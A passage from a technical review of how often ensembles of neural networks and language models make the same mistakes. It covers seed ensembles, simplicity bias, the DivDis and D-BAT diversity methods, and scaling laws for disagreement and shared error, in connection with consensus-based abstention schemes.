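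Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The test avoids the limit on disagreement scores by also using logic, but it misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the test could show only 2 to 11 percent to be false. A detector trained on known shared errors ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement 82 percent of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65 percent on new ones.

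Exposing 40 percent of errors is still useful. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, a second model's disagreement with an answer predicted errors better than the first model's uncertainty. The method needed no labels and only one pass through the second model.

### When every model is wrong

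Pairwise figures like these don't determine how often all the models in a larger ensemble fail together. The table shows which of three models, A, B and C, are wrong on each of four questions in two imaginary cases.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A and B | A and C | B and C | None |
| Case 2 | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise statistic is identical. But only the second case has a question that all three models get wrong.

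*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the joint rate directly. All 67 language models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2 percent. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate is uncertain, and the 95 percent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. It was accurate for pairs, but its underestimate grew steadily as Chen added language models.

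Chen's explanation is that a fraction π of questions defeats every model, while on the rest the models fail independently with some probability $a$. The chance that all $m$ models fail is then

$$\pi+(1-\pi)a^m.$$

If π is 5 percent and $a$ is 20 percent, two models both fail on 8.8 percent of questions, and five models all fail on 5.03 percent. Adding more models barely lowers the rate of shared failure further.

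The question format had a large effect. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions, there were none that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. One lucky guess makes a strict consensus rule abstain when the other models are wrong, but wrong guesses will also make it abstain on many questions that the other models get right.

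Chen's joint failure rates are upper limits on how often a consensus scheme would accept a wrong answer. When all 67 models fail a mathematics problem, they may give different wrong answers, and the scheme would then abstain. For a pool of that size, the rate of unanimous wrong answers is therefore at most 5.2 percent. Smaller pools would have more joint failures.

### From different models to different seeds

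Most of these studies compare different models, whereas the members of a deep ensemble differ only in seed and share a developer, an architecture, training data and a level of accuracy. Most of these similarities are associated with more shared error in the studies above, so figures for different models probably understate how often members of a seed ensemble make the same mistake. However, leaderboards include models built from the same trained network, which have more in common than two separate training runs, and this pushes the figures in the other direction.

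Repeated answers from a single trained model give a rough upper limit on how often separately trained networks make the same mistake. Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. In Ding's main experiment, 53 people on a graduate course collected 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On about three-quarters of the science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer to those questions was wrong 48 percent of the time. For 28 percent of the questions, everyone who asked GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. Retraining from a new seed changes more than resampling does, so the error correlation in a seed ensemble should fall somewhere between that of repeated samples from one model and that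 of different models.

We can narrow this down with published results on seeds. Suppose two networks each have error rate ε and give different labels to a fraction $D$ of inputs. Whenever they differ, at least one is wrong and both may be. All their other errors come in identical pairs, so the fraction $S$ of inputs that get the same wrong label from both satisfies

$$\varepsilon-D\le S\le\varepsilon-\tfrac{D}{2}.$$

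Two studies report the figures we need. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch with different seeds, and 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, from a shared pre-trained network. They tested both classifiers on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. We calculated the last two columns of the table from the bounds.

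| Networks and test | Error rate | Pairs disagree | Same wrong label | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, familiar sentences | 16% | 6.9% | 9–13% | At least 10% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24% | 16% | 8–16% | At least 10% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 14% | 6.4% | 7–11% | At least 8% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74% | 51% | 23–49% | At least 47% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48% | 25% | 23–35% | At least 30% |

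In every row, another run would repeat at least 30% of a network's mistakes with the same wrong label. For BERT, it would repeat more than half. Disagreement is also well below the error rate in every row, whereas the two nearly matched in Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

In the ObjectNet rows, disagreement more than tripled for ResNet-50, so an engineer watching the average would notice that something had changed. But when two networks agreed on an image's label, that label was wrong at least 47 percent of the time. Larger ensembles would do better, though perhaps not by much. All 100 BERT runs were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 familiar examples, about a third of the errors an average run makes. McCoy and colleagues thought some of those examples were labeled incorrectly.

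### Runs that score alike and behave differently

The same two studies provide the best evidence in favour of seed ensembles. D'Amour and colleagues describe training as *underspecified* when it can produce many networks with equally good test scores that behave differently on new inputs. Their ResNet-50 copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated photographs. They present such variation as a danger for anyone who deploys a single network, but an ensemble can use it, because networks that have learned different things can contradict each other.

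McCoy and colleagues found larger differences. Their 100 runs all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on familiar sentences. They then tested whether the runs used a shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the same words. A network using this shortcut wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs fell into two groups, one that used grammar and one that mostly ignored word order, and that training had led the two groups to separate regions of possible weights.

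This is what a consensus scheme needs, provided the ensemble includes a run from each group. If 80 of the 100 runs used the shortcut, an ensemble of five random runs would have about a one-in-three chance of containing only runs that used it.

The amount of variation also depends on the network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs each of BERT's base and large versions on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test-set error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the base version and 2.24 for the large one. After allowing for the limited size of the test set, these fell to 0.21 and 2.08, so only the base version's runs were nearly equal in quality.

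All these BERT runs started from an already pre-trained network, so the seed affected only the last stage of training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pre-training itself, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Accuracy was generally stable across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose training had been unstable. Individual answers were much less stable. Agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5.

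That figure isn't comparable to the error consistencies above, because van der Wal and colleagues calculated kappa on the models' answers, not on whether those answers were correct. It does show that pre-training from a new seed can change many of a small model's answers. Some of that disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models of every size did no better than chance on several of the harder tests.

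Even among McCoy and colleagues' runs, the variation was confined to certain kinds of sentence. For example, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". None of the 100 runs got more than 4 percent of such pairs right, or more than 5 percent on any of four other constructions. Since there were only two possible answers, nearly all the runs gave the same wrong answer on most of these sentences. McCoy and colleagues could detect these shared mistakes only because they had written sentences whose correct answers they knew.

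## Why do the networks share mistakes, and can training make them differ?

McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs each used a different seed, yet nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer on some kinds of sentences. Those mistakes must come from something the runs had in common.

Suppose several networks learn to tell cows from camels, and in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A rule based only on the ground and a rule based on the animal both fit these photographs perfectly. If every network learns the ground rule, they all label a cow on a beach "camel", and the ensemble acts on that label without querying anyone.

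### The same data and the same labels

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same photographs, so none of them ever sees a cow on a beach. Giving each member its own photographs won't help if they all come from the same farms. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, split a training set at random and trained a separate group of networks on each part. Although the groups shared no training images, the orders in which they learned to classify a common set of test images were almost perfectly correlated, because their training data came from the same source.

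Labelling errors can also make networks fail together, but probably only when the errors follow a pattern. If labellers call every calf a camel, any network that fits the labels will do the same. Random errors contain no such rule to learn. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels of a set of animal pictures, 100 networks memorised all the wrong labels, but in different orders. This suggests that each network memorises random errors in its own way, though the evidence is indirect because a real dataset has a few wrong labels among many right ones.

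### A model family that can't express the truth

If each network received only the average colour of a photograph, it could not tell a cow on sand from a camel on sand, even with thousands of beach cows in the training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of error *capacity loss*, the gap between the true predictor and the best one the model family can express. It doesn't show up as disagreement, because none of the networks can represent the right answer.

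More data can make this failure harder to notice. Under standard statistical conditions, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on the best predictor in the family as data accumulates. Its variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but the capacity loss does not change. Neural networks violate some of those conditions, so this is only a rough guide for them.

Hacohen and colleagues removed the non-linear steps from an image classifier, which greatly limits what it can express, and trained 100 copies. Average accuracy fell from 56 to 43 percent. On most images, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong, and this pattern was stronger than among copies of the full classifier. The full classifier learned the same images first, and then many that the limited one never learned.

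### The easiest feature

A large network can represent the shape of a cow but may learn only the ground, because gradient descent has a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong this bias can be. They built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Four standard image architectures reached 100 percent accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs hardly changed their predictions, but randomly swapping the digits made the predictions useless. All four had learned only the digit, although one could learn to tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

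On artificial data, Shah and colleagues could measure a feature's simplicity exactly, by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 complex ones predicted the label equally well. In another test, networks still used only the simple feature, although it allowed only 95 percent accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that the weights on the complex feature stay close to their random starting values. A plausible reason is that gradient descent changes a weight only if that reduces the training error, and once a network can predict nearly all the labels from the ground, using legs and humps as well would reduce that error very little.

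Ensembles of independently trained networks also ignored every complex feature in these datasets. Shah and colleagues suspect that ordinary ensembles improve accuracy by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by finding complex ones such as shape.

Natural data may not contain one feature that is much easier to learn than the rest, as these datasets do. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They define one and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group of examples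 may be more complex for a model than another.

When two features are about equally easy to learn, the seed may determine which one a network learns. That would explain why McCoy and colleagues' runs split between grammar and word order on some sentences but nearly all agreed on others.

### The same order of learning

Networks also share mistakes because they learn examples in much the same order. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tracked which images each copy classified correctly as training progressed. Most images went quickly from being wrong in nearly all copies to being right in nearly all of them. If the copies had learned independently, a typical image would have been right in some copies and wrong in others.

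They scored each image by how early the copies learned it. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older architecture with nearly twice the error rate. In our example, every run would learn the cows on grass early. If the training data included a few cows on beaches, every run would leave them until late, and they would be among the images still misclassified when training stopped.

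The copies also tended to give the same label when they were wrong. On photographs of indoor scenes, which belong to none of the categories in the training data, they agreed far more often than they would have by labelling at random. They agreed more on images that more closely resembled the training photographs. Among unfamiliar inputs, an ensemble is therefore least likely to abstain on those that resemble its training data.

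This order depends on more than the images. AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. On some artificial datasets, the networks had no common order. Hacohen and colleagues don't explain why some images are easier for networks than others. Simplicity bias is an obvious candidate, which would make the common order partly another of its effects.

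### What a new seed leaves unchanged

A new seed changes how each run responds to the causes above, but it doesn't change the causes themselves. The training data still has no photograph of a cow on a beach, the calves are still mislabelled, the network can still express only what it could before, and the colour of the ground is still easier to learn than an animal's shape.

Other changes to training do more to make networks differ. Photographs from another source might show cows on beaches. A new architecture changes what the network can express and may change which features are easy to learn, though all four architectures in Shah and colleagues' study relied on the digit. Different pretraining might teach a network about animal shapes before it trains on the cow photographs. Starting every member from the same pretrained network makes the members more alike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate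 that, in small language models, two members that share the first half of their training have about 63 percent less spread than separate runs would.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) measured how much such changes matter. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with other classifiers of similar accuracy (74 to 78 percent), so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results. For each pair, they counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. We calculated the error consistency, κ, from their figures.

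| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Images only one gets right | Error consistency κ | Accuracy of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.5% | 0.77 | 77% |
| Architecture | 10–15% | 0.60–0.71 | 77–80% |
| Training objective, same images | 12–13% | 0.65–0.66 | 78% |
| Training data, often with the objective | 12–23% | 0.37–0.65 | 80–83% |

If errors were independent, exactly one of two classifiers would be right on about 36 percent of images. Retraining with a new random seed produces a much lower percentage. The biggest difference came from ALIGN, a model trained on pictures and text from the web, which classified the ImageNet photographs without any training on ImageNet labels. Models trained in such different ways also had different strengths: CLIP, another model trained on web pictures and text, was better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 was better on nature.

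Even so, many shared errors remained. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted 7,154 images that both classifiers got wrong when only the seed differed, 6,246 when the architecture differed, and 5,192 when one classifier was CLIP. Changing nearly everything about the training removed only about a quarter of the shared errors. The results also suggest that models' mistakes depend on how different their training was, even when different companies trained them. Language models from different companies may make so many of the same mistakes because the companies train on similar text with similar methods.

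### DivDis

A designer can make disagreement among members part of the training objective. The cows and camels example comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which uses it to explain one such method, DivDis. DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called *heads*, each of which gives its own answer. The heads are all trained to fit the labelled photographs, and to give statistically independent answers on a second, unlabelled set in which animals and backgrounds appear in new combinations.

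For heads $f_1, f_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

$L$ is a head's log loss on the labelled photographs. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers across the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. The disagreement score of the same name compares members on a single input. $R$ penalises a head whose overall share of "cow" answers is far from what the designer expects. Without it, a head could make $I$ zero by answering "cow" to every unlabelled photograph. The designer chooses the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

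Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Two heads that both classify by the ground have a mutual information of 0.69 nats. If the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first, it still depends only on the ground, and the mutual information is still 0.69 nats because each answer determines the other. If one head classifies by the ground and the other by the animal, the mutual information is zero. This is why Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement.

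The full procedure is:

1. Draw a batch of labelled photographs and a batch of unlabelled ones, compute the three terms, and adjust the weights to reduce their sum. Repeat until training converges.
2. Rank the unlabelled photographs by how far the heads' predictions differ.
3. Ask a person to label the few at the top, usually 16 in the experiments.
4. Keep the head that is most accurate on those and discard the rest.

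A consensus scheme would keep all the heads instead of choosing one, and query whenever they disagree. Lee and colleagues tested the accuracy of the chosen head and did not test abstention, but their results show whether the heads included a good hypothesis.

In one test, every waterbird in the training data appeared on water and every landbird on land. Each method's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 percent, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 percent. Picking the ensemble's better member with DivDis's labelling step raised its score only to 36.0 percent, so neither member had learned much about the birds. On Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs, DivDis exceeded 75 percent accuracy on new combinations, where ordinary training did no better than guessing.

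It was less impressive on photographs of celebrities, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55 percent. Three rival methods reached 64 to 81 percent when Lee and colleagues tuned them using information about the groups, but only 24 to 41 percent without that information.

### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. Their method is called D-BAT, short for diversity-by-disagreement training. The first network trains normally and, in our example, probably learns the ground rule. The second also fits the labelled photographs, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled ones. If the two networks give "cow" probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

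$$-\ln\bigl(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\bigr).$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two networks would give different labels if each picked one at random using its own probabilities. When the first network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 if the second also gives it 0.9, but 0.20 if the second gives it 0.1.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case with two features that predict the label equally well. If the first network uses one feature and the unlabelled inputs contain the features in mismatched combinations, the best second network uses only the other feature.

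D-BAT is more promising for a consensus scheme than training with new random seeds. Pagliardini and colleagues say they aim to find a good hypothesis among the few simplest, which may not be the simplest one. If simpler hypotheses have more prior weight, each new network moves roughly one step down the list that the α rule uses. But D-BAT doesn't compute weights, so the designer can't tell when to stop adding networks.

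The table shows the accuracy of the better of two networks. In the first two tasks, a digit and a picture predict the label equally well in training, but only the picture predicts it in the test.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs from the test conditions | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats or dresses | 53% | 95% | 89% |
| Cars or trucks | 50% | 73% | 58% |
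| Tumours, new hospital | 80% | 93% | 89% |

On everyday objects drawn or photographed in different styles, D-BAT made no clear difference to a single network.

Pagliardini and colleagues came close to testing abstention. They trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 categories, used the other five as unlabelled inputs, and then tested the ensembles on images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other categories. Ordinary ensembles labelled many of these unfamiliar images with more than 90 percent confidence. The D-BAT ensembles' confidence was mostly below 70 percent, and they were almost as accurate on familiar images (91.2 percent, compared with 92 percent for ordinary ensembles).

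### Finding the unlabelled inputs

Both methods depend on unlabelled inputs in which the features don't always appear together. If the unlabelled photographs also show every cow on grass and every camel on sand, the methods can't use them to separate the ground rule from the animal rule. Replacing the vehicles in the unlabelled images with frogs, cats and other things caused the drop from 73 to 58 percent on cars and trucks.

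The proportion of unlabelled photographs that break the pattern also matters. If only a tenth do, a head that classifies by the ground and one that classifies by the animal have a mutual information of 0.37 nats. DivDis would then penalise the pair we want, and could push one of the heads towards answers that fit neither rule.

Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that the second network can learn to tell the unlabelled images from the labelled ones, for example if they came from a different camera. It can then copy the rule based on the ground for labelled photographs and reverse it for unlabelled ones, so the networks disagree as they were trained to without either having learned anything about cows.

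The deeper problem for safety is that the designer needs examples of the shift before it happens. Lee and colleagues can collect photographs from the new setting because they know what it is. Preparing Khan and Šiljak's predictors for the slippery floor would have required footage of sliding blocks. Randomized prior functions don't need such examples, but the differences they introduce are random.

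### Penalties that make strong networks worse

Many earlier methods reward disagreement on the labelled training data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four such rewards in a study of 574 ensembles. The rewards improved 73 percent of 86 ensembles of small networks, but they made 61 percent of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29 percent. On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 percent.

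Rewarding disagreement can hurt an ensemble of large networks because they are already confident and correct on most inputs, where disagreement can only do harm. Suppose two networks each give the right label a probability of 0.99. Their average has a log loss of 0.01. If the reward pushes one of them down to 0.6, the average falls to 0.795 and the loss rises to 0.23. To avoid this, the reward would have to act only on inputs the ensemble would get wrong, which would already make it a perfect error detector.

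To see where the extra disagreement fell, Abe and colleagues took the inputs on which the rewarded ensembles disagreed most and checked how an ordinary ensemble had classified them. The ordinary ensemble had classified most of them correctly, and that share rose with the strength of the reward. Abe and colleagues were interested in accuracy, but the finding matters even more for abstention, because each input the ordinary ensemble had right could become a needless query.

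This is consistent with the results for DivDis and D-BAT, which train networks to disagree on separate inputs, chosen because the labelled data may not determine their labels. Abe and colleagues note that earlier studies reported significant gains only for small networks or when the method had other data to train on.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried rewarding disagreement in small language models that predict text one byte at a time. They trained a model for 62.5 percent of its full run and then split it into two copies. One copy continued normally, while the other got a reward for predicting differently from the first. The table gives results in bits per byte for the smallest model, which has 2.8 million parameters.

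| Pair of models | Average member's loss | Spread | Ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split late, no reward | 1.542 | 0.007 | 1.535 |
| Split late, with reward | 1.554 | 0.020 | 1.534 |
| Separate seeds throughout | 1.542 | 0.030 | 1.512 |

The reward nearly tripled the spread, but the average member's error rose by almost as much as the spread did, so the shared error hardly changed. The reward added errors that the members didn't share, rather than exposing the errors they did share. Across four sizes, up to 51 million parameters, the spread grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, and the rise in the members' average error offset 93 to 106 percent of that increase. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the penalty pointless.

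The experiment covers only one pair at each size, and the reward had to counteract the networks' long shared training history. Separate seeds did better on every measure, which shows that a new seed removes some shared error in these models. Nobody has tested whether a reward would do better in larger models with separate training histories.

### Useful disagreement and noise

Suppose a farm's camera takes 10,000 photographs a day, and in 20 of them an animal stands on the wrong ground. An ensemble of one network that relies on the ground and one that relies on the animal disagrees on those 20 and sends them to a person. Now suppose both networks rely on the ground, but a reward has made the second contradict the first on a random 3 percent of photographs. The person gets 300 photographs a day, and on average fewer than one of them is among the 20. The second ensemble is still more diverse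 by most disagreement scores.

Forced disagreement is informative when the new member fits the labelled data as well as an ordinary one and differs only where those data leave the answer open. A designer can check the fit with held-out data, and a member that does worse there is probably adding noise. A network that had learned to recognise the camera would also pass this check, so the designer needs labels for a sample of the inputs on which the networks disagree. If an ordinary network was already right on nearly all of them, the disagreement is causing needless abstention, but if it was often wrong, the new member has learned something the others missed.

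Even well-placed disagreement covers only the alternatives that training finds. If one head classifies by the ground and the other by the sky, as might happen, both would misclassify a cow on a beach under a desert sky. More heads would help with that, but not with every cause of shared error. Heads that receive only the average colour of a photograph can't recognise an animal's shape, however strongly the objective rewards them for differing. And if the labellers called every calf a camel, every head must make the same mistake to fit the labels.

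## Do larger models disagree less, and does shared error grow?

Most of the networks in these experiments are far smaller than the ones a safety scheme would have to supervise. In 2021, Hubinger objected to ensembles partly because he expected variance between training runs to keep falling as networks grew.

Larger networks make fewer mistakes, so they disagree less, and this drop in disagreement isn't bad in itself. Abstaining when networks disagree becomes a weaker defence only if disagreement falls faster than their shared error.

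### Variance in wide networks

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) found that as simple networks became wider, their variance fell along with their *bias*, the error of the average prediction over many training runs. Statisticians had traditionally expected larger models to have lower bias but higher variance. The variance due to the training process itself also fell with width, once the networks had more parameters than they needed to fit the data.

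Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that larger networks don't always have lower variance. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at widths from one-eighth to four times the usual width. At each width they trained six copies, each on a random half of the training images. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance first rose and then fell. Making networks deeper instead of wider lowered the bias but raised the variance.

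Yang and colleagues' networks differed in training data as well as seed, so the total variance is an upper limit on the variance from seeds alone. They also tested the networks on images unlike the training data. Most of the lost accuracy came from higher bias, and variance rose relatively little. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore can't reveal most of the extra error on unfamiliar inputs.

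### Ensembles of ensembles

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation of why disagreement might shrink with model size. It starts from the fact that averages vary less than the individual values. Suppose half of all training runs give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Single runs disagree sharply, with a mutual-information score of 0.37 nats. If we average the runs in groups of 64, nearly every group's average lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score between groups is only about 0.005 nats.

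The conflict between the runs is as large as before, but it is now inside the groups. Kirsch writes this as an exact identity:

$$\text{disagreement among all runs}=\text{disagreement between groups}+\text{average disagreement within groups}.$$

As the groups grow, the first term on the right goes to zero and the second makes up the whole total. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. Larger groups disagreed less on these unfamiliar images, and their disagreement became a slightly less reliable way to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

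The hypothesis is that a wide network already acts like an ensemble. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, and if those units act like separate predictors, the network's answer is an average. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. In Young's collapse, too, each member has averaged over the hypotheses before anyone compares the members, but the cause there is the training loss rather than the network's width.

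In networks that classify handwritten digits, mutual information, which measures disagreement, fell as width grew, while accuracy stayed about the same. Yet it became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. Lower disagreement scores can therefore still rank inputs well, but an abstention threshold chosen for a narrow network would be too high for a wide one. Kirsch also split large networks into sub-models and found that these disagreed more than the whole networks did. This is a small step towards Cohen's idea of extracting diverse hypotheses from one network, though the sub-models may not correspond to different theories of the world.

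Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations might fit the results. One supporting argument uses the theory of infinitely wide networks to claim that all seeds converge on the same function. This holds only if the untrained networks' outputs are close to zero, which weakens the argument. Otherwise, on inputs that the data don't constrain, part of each network's random starting function survives training, as in Young's linear example.

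### Three power laws

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement and shared error change as language models get larger. They used four sets of public models that differ only in seed, a set of their own small models that read text one byte at a time, and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size. The two models in each Qwen pair come from different generations, so they differ in more than seed.

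The public models predicted 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026, so they were less likely to have seen the text in training. The researchers calculated each ensemble's spread, which is how much pooling its members' predictions reduces the loss. The spread of a small ensemble tends to be lower than that of a very large one, so the researchers multiplied it by $S/(S-1)$, where $S$ is the number of members.

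The first law is that spread falls with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

$$\text{spread}\propto N^{-\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger therefore has 17 to 37 percent less spread. The mutual-information score fell at similar rates.

Under the second law, shared error also falls as a power of $N$, but faster. The exponents range from 0.17 to 0.33, which means shared error falls by 32 to 53 percent for each tenfold increase in size. The last column of the table extends both laws to a trillion parameters and gives the share of the average member's reducible loss that would be visible as spread. The brackets show how this projection changes with the estimate of unavoidable loss.

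| Models | Parameters | Spread exponent | Shared-error exponent | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14–405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 7 million–1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma text | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Delphi | 447 million–9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |
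| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5–15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Byte-level models | 0.9–170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11–14%) |

(These fits leave out the smallest Pythia and DataDecide models. With them included, Pythia's spread exponent drops to 0.14.)

Hubinger was right that disagreement falls as models grow, but it falls slowly, and shared error falls faster. The share of error visible as disagreement therefore rises over the sizes tested, from 8 to 11 percent in Pythia, from 5 to 11 percent in the C4 models, from 9 to 11 percent in the Dolma models and from 9 to 13 percent in Delphi. These shares are for an ensemble of unlimited size, and a pair of models would reveal half as much.

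These models therefore share about nine-tenths of their reducible loss, and at least two-thirds would still be shared at a trillion parameters, according to the best projections. The trend is encouraging, but an ensemble that exposes a fifth of its members' error still misses most of it.

The slow decline also counts against the simplest version of Kirsch's hypothesis. If a network averaged independent parts, and their number grew in proportion to its width, disagreement would fall as one over the width. In the byte-level models, the number of parameters grows with the cube of the width, so the spread exponent would be about 0.33. The measured exponent is 0.08, or 0.12 on text like the training data. If these networks do average parts, the parts must be strongly correlated, or their number must grow much more slowly than the width.

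Other things change along these curves besides size. In Delphi, for example, the larger models also trained on far more text. Training data alone seems to matter less, since the byte-level models' spread changed little after about 25 bytes of training data per parameter. Spread was often several times higher on specialised material (such as chess games, molecular formulas and formal mathematics) than on web text, but it still fell as models grew.

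### Whether the spread falls in the right places

An average share doesn't show which inputs the members disagree on. To check this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger language model as a stand-in for the truth, estimated the members' error at each point in the text, and measured how well different scores predicted that error. A result of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predicting no better than always guessing the average error.

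For the largest public models in this test, spread scored between 0.27 and 0.54, while the entropy of a single member's prediction scored between 0.10 and 0.27. In the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The public-model result is one of the better ones for ensembles, because large public models are closer to the models that matter here. But the test can't detect a mistake that the larger model also makes, and for Delphi and Qwen the larger model came from the same family as the members.

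Spread also fell fastest on the easiest words and more slowly on the hardest. As models grow, a larger share of their disagreement is therefore on words that are hard to predict.

Abe and colleagues found that one larger network can do about as well as an ensemble of smaller ones. The two laws imply that if spread keeps falling more slowly than shared error, then beyond some size it is better to divide the parameters among several members. For two Pythia models trained on a fixed amount of text, that size is somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters each. With training compute fixed instead, the estimate for the C4 models is 20 to 750 billion parameters. On ordinary text, most of the ensembles tested still had a higher loss than the larger single model.

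### The unavoidable loss

The visible share depends on a number that nobody can measure directly, the unavoidable loss $E$. If $\bar L$ is the average member's loss, then

$$\text{visible share}=\frac{\text{spread}}{\bar L-E}.$$

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the unavoidable loss, $E$, by finding the value at which their power laws best fit the losses of 28 ensembles. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The range ends at 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved that loss, the lowest of any model they tested, and $E$ can't be higher than a loss a model has achieved. The table applies the formula to their figures for Delphi.

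| Assumed unavoidable loss | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
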